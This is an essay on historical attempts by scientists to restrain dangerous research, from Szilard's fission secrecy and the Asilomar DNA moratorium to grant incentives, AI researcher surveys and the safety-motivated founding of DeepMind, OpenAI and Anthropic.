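Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron could make one nucleus emit two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would grow. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share results in this dangerous area only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries.

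Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. His warning came early enough to be useful, but he couldn't yet back it with evidence. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that no experiment then supported Szilard's speculations and that people had some reason to see him as a crank.

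Better evidence arrived in January 1939, when physicists in New York heard that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If fission also released neutrons, uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the worst would happen and taking precautions.

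In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi again, and he agreed to go along with the majority. He asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back papers the Columbia group had just submitted. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their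 papers, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results and he couldn't read theirs.

The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists supported it, a rival group in Washington promised to co-operate, and Niels Bohr agreed to ask his institute in Denmark to wait, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The plan also protected scientists' claims to their discoveries. Journals would record the date a paper was submitted but delay printing it, and only co-operating laboratories would see the results.

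Joliot refused, cabling on 7 April that he favored publishing now. His team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The journal printed the estimate on 22 April, and the Columbia group gave up on secrecy and released its own papers.

Weart found several reasons for Joliot's refusal. Joliot believed in open science and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away. If other groups published first, his team might struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. He found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, only by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The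 Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, gives a simpler explanation, that one American letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. In both accounts, Joliot thought the Americans were already publishing. He was in much the same position as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model that races because it expects its rival to race.

His paper quickly prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium, and both countries began official research. It may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. His refusal therefore undid an agreement that almost every other relevant laboratory outside the dictatorships was ready to keep.

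Even complete agreement would probably only have delayed German physicists. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Germany, so physicists there already knew what to investigate. Weart points out that few places could do the neutron experiment, so the delay might have been more than a few weeks, but nothing in the plan would have stopped a German laboratory from eventually doing it.

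### What physicists later withheld, and its effect on Germany

Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939, but Americans kept publishing for months. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. He also suggested to a government committee that young physicists who stopped publishing should receive extra pay, because they were giving up a chance to make their reputations. The committee did almost nothing and left secrecy to the physicists.

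In the spring of 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor running on ordinary uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and carbon was the most convenient candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the encouraging result, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper describing how a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't noticed its connection to fission.

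Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, arranged for journal editors to send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without a government order. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when the *Physical Review* should print the secret research.

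Szilard had been making much the same argument for over a year, but the war had changed, with German troops now chasing the remnants of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists' earlier discussions probably helped them act quickly once they were frightened, but the appeals alone had not been enough.

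Weart thought that withholding Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 German physicists measured how many neutrons graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed and decided that it was too many. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. If they had read that Fermi's carbon absorbed very few neutrons, they might have questioned their own result.

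Later research makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements and found that both sides had used the wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The error raised the German figure for how readily carbon absorbs neutrons from about 7.7 to 9.2 millibarns. One German physicist had calculated that no reactor could work above 7.8, so even the correct figure left hardly any margin. A reactor made from this graphite would have needed to be impractically large.

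The graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported this in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron but concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. American firms made purer carbon because they had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and could get top priority for war production. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry badly needed coke of any kind.

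The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's number that purer carbon might work, which Hanle soon suggested anyway, but they would still have needed the coke. They might have looked for purer material a year earlier, while the army was still interested. The secrecy also kept the result from possible allies. Weart notes that British scientists regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that Soviet scientists at first gave it little thought.

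Other historians give secrecy a small part in the German failure. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, considers the two countries' programmes comparable until the summer of 1942. After that, the war made research in Germany difficult and sometimes impossible, while the Americans invested enormous sums. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes the German effort as a research programme that never became a production programme. Grace reached a similar conclusion in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a case study for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

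### Which country, not which technology

Szilard also tried to speed up Allied work on an atomic bomb while he was trying to slow Germany's. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which initially received $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects, together costing about $300,000. At the time, a single wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

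Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb arrived. In his account, the turning point was a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, then took control of the work and accelerated it.

Szilard cared about which country would have the bomb first. Nobody in 1939 was working on a protection that they could have finished with more time. The closest thing to such a protection came later, when Bush urged the American government to put the bomb under international control before any other country had built one. Such a system would have come before the arms race that Bush, Bohr and Szilard all foresaw. Even military men took the idea seriously at first, but people abandoned it as relations with the Soviet Union broke down.

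Wellerstein regards the secrecy campaign as Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to a system for reviewing publications, which the Manhattan Project later absorbed. A failed appeal can therefore leave behind an arrangement that works later. That arrangement may also last longer than intended. The people who set up the secrecy expected most of it to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

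### The pause before Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment made scientists worry that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross into new species and escape from the laboratory. The same experiment also raised entrepreneurs' commercial hopes.

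In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought seven scientists together at MIT. They wrote an open letter, which *Science* printed on 26 July, asking researchers to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, "was universally observed". Nobody could have confirmed that in every laboratory, but even near-universal restraint is far more than Szilard achieved in 1939.

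About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed on guidelines for carrying out the experiments safely, and the pause ended after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, turned many of the guidelines into formal rules in June 1976, nearly two years after Berg's letter. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that NIH relaxed the rules over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

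Berg asked for much less than Szilard. His letter tied the pause to a conference instead of leaving it open-ended, and a biologist who complied lost some months of work, whereas Joliot risked losing both a discovery and the money to develop it. The letter was also public, so everyone could see what others had agreed to. Berg's group included some of the best-known people in the field, such as James Watson.

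The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development, including these two. It suggests that self-governance efforts are more likely when the risks are obvious, the field is small, the government might otherwise step in, and journals and respected scientists support them. By 1940, fission research met most of these conditions. But six cases are too few to show which conditions matter, especially since failed appeals may have left no record.

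Government action was a real threat in the 1970s. On the day NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban on the research, which would have stopped it at Harvard and MIT. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's companion study, *The Asilomar Conference*, concludes that the conference plausibly averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. *Self-Regulation of Science*, a history of the first NIH guidelines, counts this as four decades of successful self-regulation. Grace does not judge whether avoiding regulation was good for society. Someone who thinks biology needed stricter laws could see Asilomar as a case where voluntary safety work weakened the demand for them.

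Asilomar changed the order of events, because containment rules came before the experiments that biologists had put off. Seven months was enough because they already knew most of what containment required, such as keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI needed a long series of new insights, and a seven-month pause would hardly help produce them.

The new order didn't prevent a disaster either, as far as anyone can tell. Grace found that the dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and that experts disagree about whether scientists should have known this at the time. The lasting benefit seems to have been better safety practice in laboratories generally.

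Neither discipline moved to a different subject. The physicists went on studying fission but kept results private, and the biologists went back to joining DNA with added precautions. Handling dangerous work more carefully in this way is a kind of safety culture, and it may be easier to bring about than getting AGI researchers to choose retirement, as Yudkowsky thought they would need to.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

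Money can change what scientists study more directly than an open letter can, and its effect is easier to measure. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used NIH data to estimate how far scientists will move from their usual work for funding. NIH mostly lets applicants choose their own topics, but it also issues calls that set money aside for proposals on particular diseases, groups of patients or methods. Myers studied 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million, and compared their subjects with what scientists had published before.

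A scientist who stays close to earlier work can reuse old data, equipment and expertise. If many scientists apply only when a call is close to what they already do, and large sums are needed to attract anyone from further away, scientists must lose a lot by changing direction. A generous call also attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning, so Myers's model includes each scientist's expectations about who else will apply.

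Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports the main estimate from an earlier version of the study. It took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference. Those figures imply a starting grant of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract gives none of these figures, but it still describes the costs of switching as large.

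At that price, the $10 million in the 2011 estimate would get ten scientists to change topic slightly for one year. jimrandomh expected the same sum to persuade 30% of AI researchers, which would be 300 people in a field of 1,000. The two figures agree only if the whole field has about 33 members. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because a scientist persuaded of a danger may change topic permanently without being paid, while one who moves for a grant may leave when it ends. But it shows how much his estimate depends on persuasion costing far less per scientist than grants.

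Targeted grants look better when the aim is to get research done on a topic, whoever does it. In an earlier dissertation, *Three Essays On The Costs Of Inducing Innovation*, Myers (2017) found that NIH can increase output in areas it chooses and that the resulting science is significantly more productive than average. The published study adds that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder doesn't have to get the typical scientist to change topics if enough good scientists already work on related ones.

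To find out what grants achieve, Myers needed to know what would have happened without them. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, he explains that he grouped applications by the institute that would pay, the panel that judged their quality and the year. Comparing applications within these groups is fairer than comparing, for example, a cancer project with a diabetes project from three years later. Donors to AI safety rarely have such large sets of similar applications.

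Applying Myers's price to AI requires some guesswork. Switching may be cheaper in AI because many researchers could test a safety method with the computers and programming skills they already have, while a biologist may have a laboratory full of animals and equipment suited to one disease. But moving from improving image recognition to proving that a self-improving AI will keep its goals is a much larger change of topic than the small one in Myers's estimate. AI companies can also offer salaries that a charity would struggle to match.

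Donors can avoid some of the switching cost by funding students, who have not yet committed to a topic. Donors also have to check that applicants change their research and not just how they describe it. A grant does not redirect an engineer who was already making a chatbot more reliable and now calls the same work safety research.

The length and size of a grant matter as well as its subject. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a nationally representative sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed, which suggests that scientists often race because they need resources.

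The result on speed is especially relevant to donors who worry about races. Joliot refused to wait partly because he feared losing money for nuclear power, and secure funding might have weakened that reason. Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists for withholding papers followed the same logic. But researchers may not do with a real grant what they said they would do with an imaginary one, and money would not have changed Joliot's principles or his doubts about his rivals.

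### What AI researchers want

AI researchers increasingly say they want more safety work. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, and *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more than it did at the time, up from 49% in 2016. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% supported giving safety more priority. That result appeared well before ChatGPT made AI famous in late 2022, so publicity about chatbots can't explain most of the rise.

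In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Respondents again broadly agreed that research on reducing risks from AI deserved more priority.

Support of 69% is more than twice what jimrandomh hoped 100 papers would achieve, but the two figures measure different things. He meant researchers who would be careful enough to build a safe AGI, whereas survey respondents can express support without having to do anything. By GuySrinivasan's guesses, concern among convinced researchers is effective only about 3% of the time on average. If so, a rise of 20 percentage points in support would add about 0.6 points of effective caution.

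The word "safety" also covers different worries. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud. Much of the support for safety may therefore be for work that does little to prevent a catastrophe from AGI.

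Some critics distrust the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from backers of earlier campaigns about existential risk, and that some researchers think this may have influenced how it framed its questions. A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested checking whether the kinds of people who were more likely to respond also gave different answers, as researchers had done for a 2019 survey. Another participant saw no good way to measure whether the sponsors' logos or the wording of the invitation had biased the results. These problems make any single percentage doubtful, but they would explain the rise since 2016 only if the bias had grown.

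A rise in support doesn't even prove that anybody changed their mind, because the field grew and later surveys reached different people. Suppose that in 2016 the field had 1,000 researchers, of whom 49% wanted more priority for safety. If 2,000 newcomers arrived by 2022 and 79% of them wanted it, overall support would reach 69% even if none of the original researchers changed their minds. Anyone who attributed that rise to a persuasion campaign would wrongly conclude that it had persuaded 200 of them.

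Researchers also answer the question relative to the priority safety has now, so the same answer can mean different things in different years. If safety research had tripled between two surveys, researchers satisfied with the new level would stop asking for more, and support would fall. Support might rise if safety research had stagnated while AI became more powerful, because the problem would have got worse.

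### Whether the work has changed

Scientists can fake a change of opinion more easily than a change in their work, but counts of safety papers have to be compared with output across the whole field. If safety papers tripled from 100 to 300 a year while all AI papers quadrupled from 10,000 to 40,000, the safety share would fall from 1% to 0.75%. Safety researchers would see their conferences filling up even though safety had become a slightly smaller part of the field. Total safety funding can mislead in the same way when spending on capabilities grows faster.

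Safety's share of research can also depend on what gets counted. Gan reports that safety received 6% of research compute at Anthropic, but that figure covers one week at a company that says it takes safety unusually seriously, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Compute may also understate theoretical work, which needs people more than chips. Headcounts can overstate safety work, because they count a student who spends one day a week on it the same as a full-time specialist unless someone adjusts for hours.

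Even if the safety share had clearly risen, the cause would be uncertain. Since 2016 AI has become much more capable, newspapers have covered its risks, companies have found commercial reasons to control their products, and donors have paid for more safety research. Each of these could have drawn researchers into the subject. They could also have reinforced one another. For example, an alarming new system might lead donors to give more and students to apply for their grants. A donor who looks only at the trend could easily take credit for a change that would have happened without the donations.

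A donor could learn more by following up on its own applicants. Many grant programmes rank applications and fund those above a cutoff, and the people just above it are usually similar to those just below. If 60% of the people just above the cutoff were working mainly on safety three years later, compared with 50% of those just below, the grants would have redirected about one researcher in ten. At $100,000 per grant, each redirected researcher would have cost $1 million.

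## AI companies founded out of concern about AI

Some people who come to believe that AGI could be dangerous decide to build it themselves, because they expect to be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it first. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, were all founded partly for this reason. Some critics conclude that warnings about AI have brought dangerous AI closer.

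By 2021, Jaan Tallinn's fund had invested in DeepMind, Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board, and Dario Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The three had discussed the Singularity Institute on a phone call in May 2011. Karnofsky, who assessed charities at GiveWell, asked Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, whether its work was useful. Tallinn credited it above all with pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which he had first heard about from the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Amodei was doubtful, and suggested that "the actions we associate with defusing the bomb" might be the ones most likely to set it off.

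### DeepMind's first investors

In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were looking for money to build AGI when few people were interested in AI. All three were connected to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account based on more than 80 interviews. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making him DeepMind's first major investor.

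Thiel already knew the Singularity Institute because he was one of its early funders, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* page links to a talk on building AGI that Hassabis gave at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. Tallinn has said that his fund skipped DeepMind's first investment round, joined two later ones and ended up with about 1% of the company. Investing in an AGI company was consistent with his fear of AGI, because he had told Karnofsky that the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not.

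The founders also wanted AGI for its own sake. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that his 2010 business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). So he would probably have kept looking for investors if Yudkowsky had never introduced him to Thiel. But Metz and colleagues report that the founders also believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about AGI and its dangers to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Concern about AGI therefore influenced whom DeepMind hired as well as who funded it.

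Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind after a warning about AI. About two years after the Thiel investment, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. He may then have helped interest Google by boasting about his investment to its chief executive, Larry Page, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*.

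Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. The founders demanded a ban on military use of their technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but rejected these terms. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder, also turned down a bid from Elon Musk, mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute. By choosing Google, the founders gave up some money for the sake of safety and gained the means to build much more powerful systems.

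### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

In July 2015 Musk and Page argued at a party about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a startup incubator, and several AI researchers. They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit at the end of that year.

Musk was convinced that Page was wrong about the danger, but he was also angry about losing DeepMind. In late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI and make it a commercial business allied with his car company, Tesla, which suggests that caution was not his only motive. He left when Altman and others resisted.

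Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit for OpenAI. Early in 2023, a few months after the company released ChatGPT, he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

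By then Yudkowsky had nearly lost hope that people would handle AI responsibly, so the compliment could also be read as a taunt. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a blog's copy of a Bloomberg newsletter, reports that he said he couldn't know whether Altman was trolling him, and that Altman declined to comment. The two men had recently taken a selfie together. Altman may well have been sincere, though, since he had written the previous December that AGI's benefits could make the scary moments on the way worthwhile.

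Altman helped found OpenAI, so he is a good source on why it exists. He is a much less reliable source on whether Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, because judging that would require comparing Yudkowsky with the researchers who made neural networks work and the companies that built the chips.

Yudkowsky said on a podcast in 2023 that after OpenAI's creation he had cried alone late at night and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." OpenAI initially emphasised distributing AI broadly, which conflicted with his belief that a single careless developer could destroy the world. In 2011 he had thought that persuading researchers could at most gain time, but if Altman is right, it can also reduce the time left.

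### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, one of the clearest decisions to fund an AI developer for the sake of safety. Karnofsky, by then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

Five years earlier, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) had declined to recommend the institute to donors. He thought its arguments would increase the risk of a catastrophe if people accepted them, because the institute encouraged developers to build AIs that pursue goals of their own, when he thought a tool that only reports its conclusions would be safer. He was not predicting that frightened people would start AI companies.

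Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work its money would pay for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A seat on the board would let Karnofsky argue for safety research and for planning ahead on policy.

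OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, although most of OpenAI's work at the time was advancing the state of the art. The foundation did not list faster AI progress among the grant's possible downsides. Karnofsky later said that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

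The foundation also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties show that money, advice and jobs moved within a small circle, but not that the grant was a mistake.

The grant was eight times the $3.75 million that the foundation gave MIRI that October (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), it was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that the main benefit to OpenAI was a respected funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. That endorsement might have helped OpenAI recruit people who would otherwise have hesitated to work on capabilities. Nobody has measured this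 effect, which could be larger than that of the money.

In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. The commenter thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so created its for-profit company and raised more money before 2019. Or its other donors might have given more. If the grant did postpone the for-profit company, it may have slowed OpenAI's shift toward commercial work.

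Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. On those figures, the $30 million grant alone would give a 26% chance of success. If OpenAI already had $100 million, the grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. If it already had $1 billion, the most its original donors had offered, the grant would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

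The commenter who had spoken with Karnofsky rejected the comparison. This commenter had sat on the board of another AI laboratory and had seen investors pay for a good story and some smaller milestones along the way. But the urn does show that the effect of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI could actually draw on. It seems unsafe to assume that OpenAI had access to the full billion, because Metz and colleagues report that it needed new financing in a hurry after Musk left in early 2018. Microsoft provided $1 billion the following year.

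### The departure that produced Anthropic

Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the critic henryaj, cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how he pushed for it. OpenAI had already built a modestly larger successor to GPT-2. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new model. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually, but other leaders backed him.

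Amodei disliked how the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI more commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and when that failed, they left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic, which planned to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later the company accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

Two of the three companies were therefore founded partly out of distrust of an earlier one. Musk didn't trust Google with DeepMind, and Amodei's group didn't trust Altman with OpenAI. Each new company gave worried people a place to work but also added a competitor. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, additional firms bring AGI closer and make it more dangerous, even if every founder means well. The model doesn't establish whether a firm with unusually cautious owners could offset these effects.

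### How many years the companies may have cost

These histories are good evidence about the founders' motives and the order of events, such as Yudkowsky introducing Hassabis to Thiel, or Hassabis giving his warning before Musk invested. But they can't be used to determine how much later anyone would have built the same systems without these companies. The founders' accounts of their motives also need some caution, since wanting to make a dangerous technology safe is a more attractive reason to give for building it than wanting to be rich or famous.

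The case for a large effect rests mainly on language models. henryaj argues that a small group of people worried about AI worked out early how predictably these models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. henryaj adds that it is not obvious anybody else was spending millions on this or wanted to. Bill Gates still doubted in 2022 that large language models could work, even though Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI for three years.

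Other companies wanted AI researchers well before OpenAI existed. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, and Hinton responded by holding an auction. DeepMind and Microsoft dropped out, and Google won at $44 million while the bids were still climbing. Fear of AGI didn't drive the bidding, but the companies were bidding for people who had improved image recognition, which doesn't prove that they would soon have paid for enormous language models.

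Google's later behaviour is hard to interpret. Some of its researchers also thought language models might lead to AGI, and it hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that Google was not many years behind, but also that OpenAI made it move sooner. Google already owned DeepMind by then, so it isn't an example of a company untouched by the safety movement. Anthropic had privately released an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out, but it isn't an example of such a company either.

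In a 2023 online discussion, participants estimated how much the safety movement had sped up AI in total. One thought it was around five years on average and was very angry about it. Another gave only a 3% chance that it was more than ten years. A third was surprised by such low figures and had believed that people thought it was 10 to 40 years. Someone defending the five-year figure argued that computing would have become so cheap within a decade that somebody would have tried the same thing anyway.

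The argument about cheap computing can be turned into a simple calculation. Suppose the cost of a training run halves every two years, and a company that believes in AGI pays $100 million for one. A less convinced company that would pay at most $25 million can afford the same run four years later. The speed-up then depends on how much less everyone else would have been willing to spend:

| Speed-up of the training run | Most that anyone else would have paid, if the believers paid $100 million |
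|---|---|
| 2 years | $50 million |
| 5 years | $18 million |
| 10 years | $3 million |
| 40 years | $95 |

For companies that had bid tens of millions of dollars for three researchers, a speed-up of 40 years looks absurd, but one of five years does not. The two-year halving time for costs is an assumption, and the AI companies' own demand may have made chips improve faster. If costs would have halved only every three years without that demand, the less convinced company with $18 million would have had to wait seven and a half years.

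Starting work on AGI early also doesn't bring its completion forward by the same amount. One participant in the discussion argued that even if the safety movement had started the work ten years early, AGI would have arrived less than four years sooner, because researchers who started late would have had better chips and could have repeated the easy discoveries quickly. The participant acknowledged that better chips would save latecomers much less time if progress needed a long series of insights.

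Developing language models earlier might also have had little effect on when AGI arrives. If AGI follows language models after a roughly fixed interval, getting GPT-3 three years early also brings AGI three years closer. But if AGI is held up by something else, such as the need for much better robots or cheaper electricity, those three years may not change its date. The estimates are all personal guesses, and none distinguishes between these cases. At most, they suggest that a speed-up of a few years is plausible and one of several decades is not.

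### Whether safety-minded founders made AI safer

Bringing dangerous AI a few years closer might be justified if the companies also made AI much safer. In the first section's example, the safe method is ten years behind. If the companies brought dangerous AI forward by five years, they would have to bring the safe method forward by more than 15 for it to come first. That would be hard, although less complete safety work could still make a catastrophe less likely.

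*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a forum post, imagines a world without the safety movement in which large language models arrive years later, as dull business software. Nobody budgets for safety, because customers are supposed to deal with any problems. When companies discover how well larger models work, they can spend billions of dollars on 2027 chips instead of 2024 chips, and progress is rapid. By the time safety looks urgent, AI systems already run much of the economy. The author calls this a story and not evidence, but uses it to argue that removing the companies founded out of concern about AI would not have bought useful time.

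The story illustrates how a later start can lead to a more sudden finish. But it removes too much, because in its world Yudkowsky never speaks to the founders and Hinton never worries about AI. A critic who blames the movement for starting AI companies would instead compare the real world with one where people gave the same warnings and nobody responded by founding DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers in that world could have used the extra years to work on safety.

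The founders can cite some differences in how their companies work. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg listed studies of how models work internally, tests for dangerous capabilities and research on governance among Google DeepMind's safety projects. He also said the company trained its models in roughly the same way as many others in the field. If so, its founders' concerns led it to do additional safety work but not to build a fundamentally different kind of AI.

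Even the additional work might have happened anyway. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter pointed out that companies have commercial reasons to study how their own models work, and doubted that the safety movement had made much difference. Someone replied by comparing companies' safety ratings with how often other researchers cited their recent papers on how models work. A correlation would be consistent with cautious companies doing more of this research, but it couldn't show that nobody else would have done it.

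A donor deciding what to fund now needs to know the effect of the next recruit, not of the first ones. One commenter argued that the early safety movement sped up AGI so much because hardly anyone else was aiming for it. One more recruit adds 5% to a group of 20 people seriously trying to build AGI, but only 0.005% to a group of 20,000. On this view, most of the damage has been done, and persuading another person to work on AI safety now carries much less risk of speeding up AGI.

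Another participant thought this counted the wrong people. Many researchers now talk about AGI because it has become respectable, but those who think independently about what comes next still set the direction for everyone else. The participant cited Anthropic, whose staff took self-improving AI seriously when most of the field still found the idea strange. The participant thought this helped the company catch up with rivals that had started far ahead. If so, a donor should worry less about how many people the money recruits than about whether it attracts the few who would work out how to build AGI sooner.

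## Whether technical safety work speeds up capability work

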